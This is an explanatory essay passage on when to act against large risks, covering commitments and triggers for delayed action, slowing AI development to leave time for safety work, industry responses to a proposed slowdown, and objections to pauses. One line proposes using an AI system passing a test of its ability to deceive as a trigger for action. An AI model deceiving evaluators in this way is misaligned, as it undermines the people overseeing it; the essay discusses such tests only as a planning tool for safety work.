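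Suppose a government delays building an asteroid deflector because it expects rockets to be far more powerful by 2060, and it has checked that a deflector built then could still prevent an impact. It pays for telescopes and keeps a small team of engineers who know how to design the mission. It also commits to start building if the chance of an impact passes 1 per cent, and in 2060 at the latest unless astronomers have ruled the impact out. This is a real plan to act later. Without the better rockets, the later-or-never result would apply. Without the engineers, the government might be unable to start in 2060, and without the commitment, its successors could say then that 2070 would be better still.

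The latest starting date must leave enough time to finish the work. If that date is unknown, people can plan to start when they observe a particular event, such as an AI system passing a certain test of its ability to deceive. They then need to be sure that they will run the test and that enough time will remain to finish the work if the system passes.

A trigger can also be too rigid, because people may learn something that makes the original plan foolish. *Procrastination Talk* offers a way to handle this. A planner with consistent preferences can decide in advance what she will do after each possible finding, so the finding gives her no reason to change the plan. People can't foresee every finding, so some later changes will be justified. But a government that postpones the work in 2060 should be able to name something it has learned since it made the promise, and having to pay now isn't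 new information. Setting the money aside in advance, or letting an independent body decide whether the trigger has been met, makes it harder to back out just because payment is due.

### Acting now to gain more time

If people don't have enough time to prepare for a risk, they may be able to delay it. Suppose advanced AI will arrive in eight years and the work needed to make it safe takes ten. Slowing AI development to three quarters of its present speed would move the arrival to about ten years and eight months from now, which leaves enough time for the safety work. But the slowdown has to begin soon. If it begins six years from now, it adds only about eight months, and the safety work will be unfinished when the AI arrives.

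In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic unilaterally committed to the first step. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed about the pace and promised to match that commitment. Outside evaluators could help companies check whether their rivals are keeping an agreement, though they don't slow anything by themselves.

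Others rejected the idea. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns, ETV Bharat reported. President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press.

A slowdown faces several serious objections. If only some companies take part, the fastest remaining developer determines the arrival date, so a company that stops while one year ahead of its rivals gains at most about a year. A badly designed pause could backfire in the ways Bostrom warns of, and any delay could postpone medical advances that would save lives.

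Slowing development may also slow the safety work. Suppose half of the ten years of work consists of tests on new systems, which researchers can carry out only as fast as companies build them. If development slows to three quarters of its present speed, the safety work takes about eleven years and eight months and finishes one year late instead of two. Whether the slowdown is worthwhile depends on how much danger remains in that year and on what people lose through the delay.

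A pause can also become endless. If companies may resume only when AI is safe, and nobody has defined "safe", someone can ask to extend the pause every year. Supporters of a pause can answer this by naming the work the extra time is for and the results that would end it.
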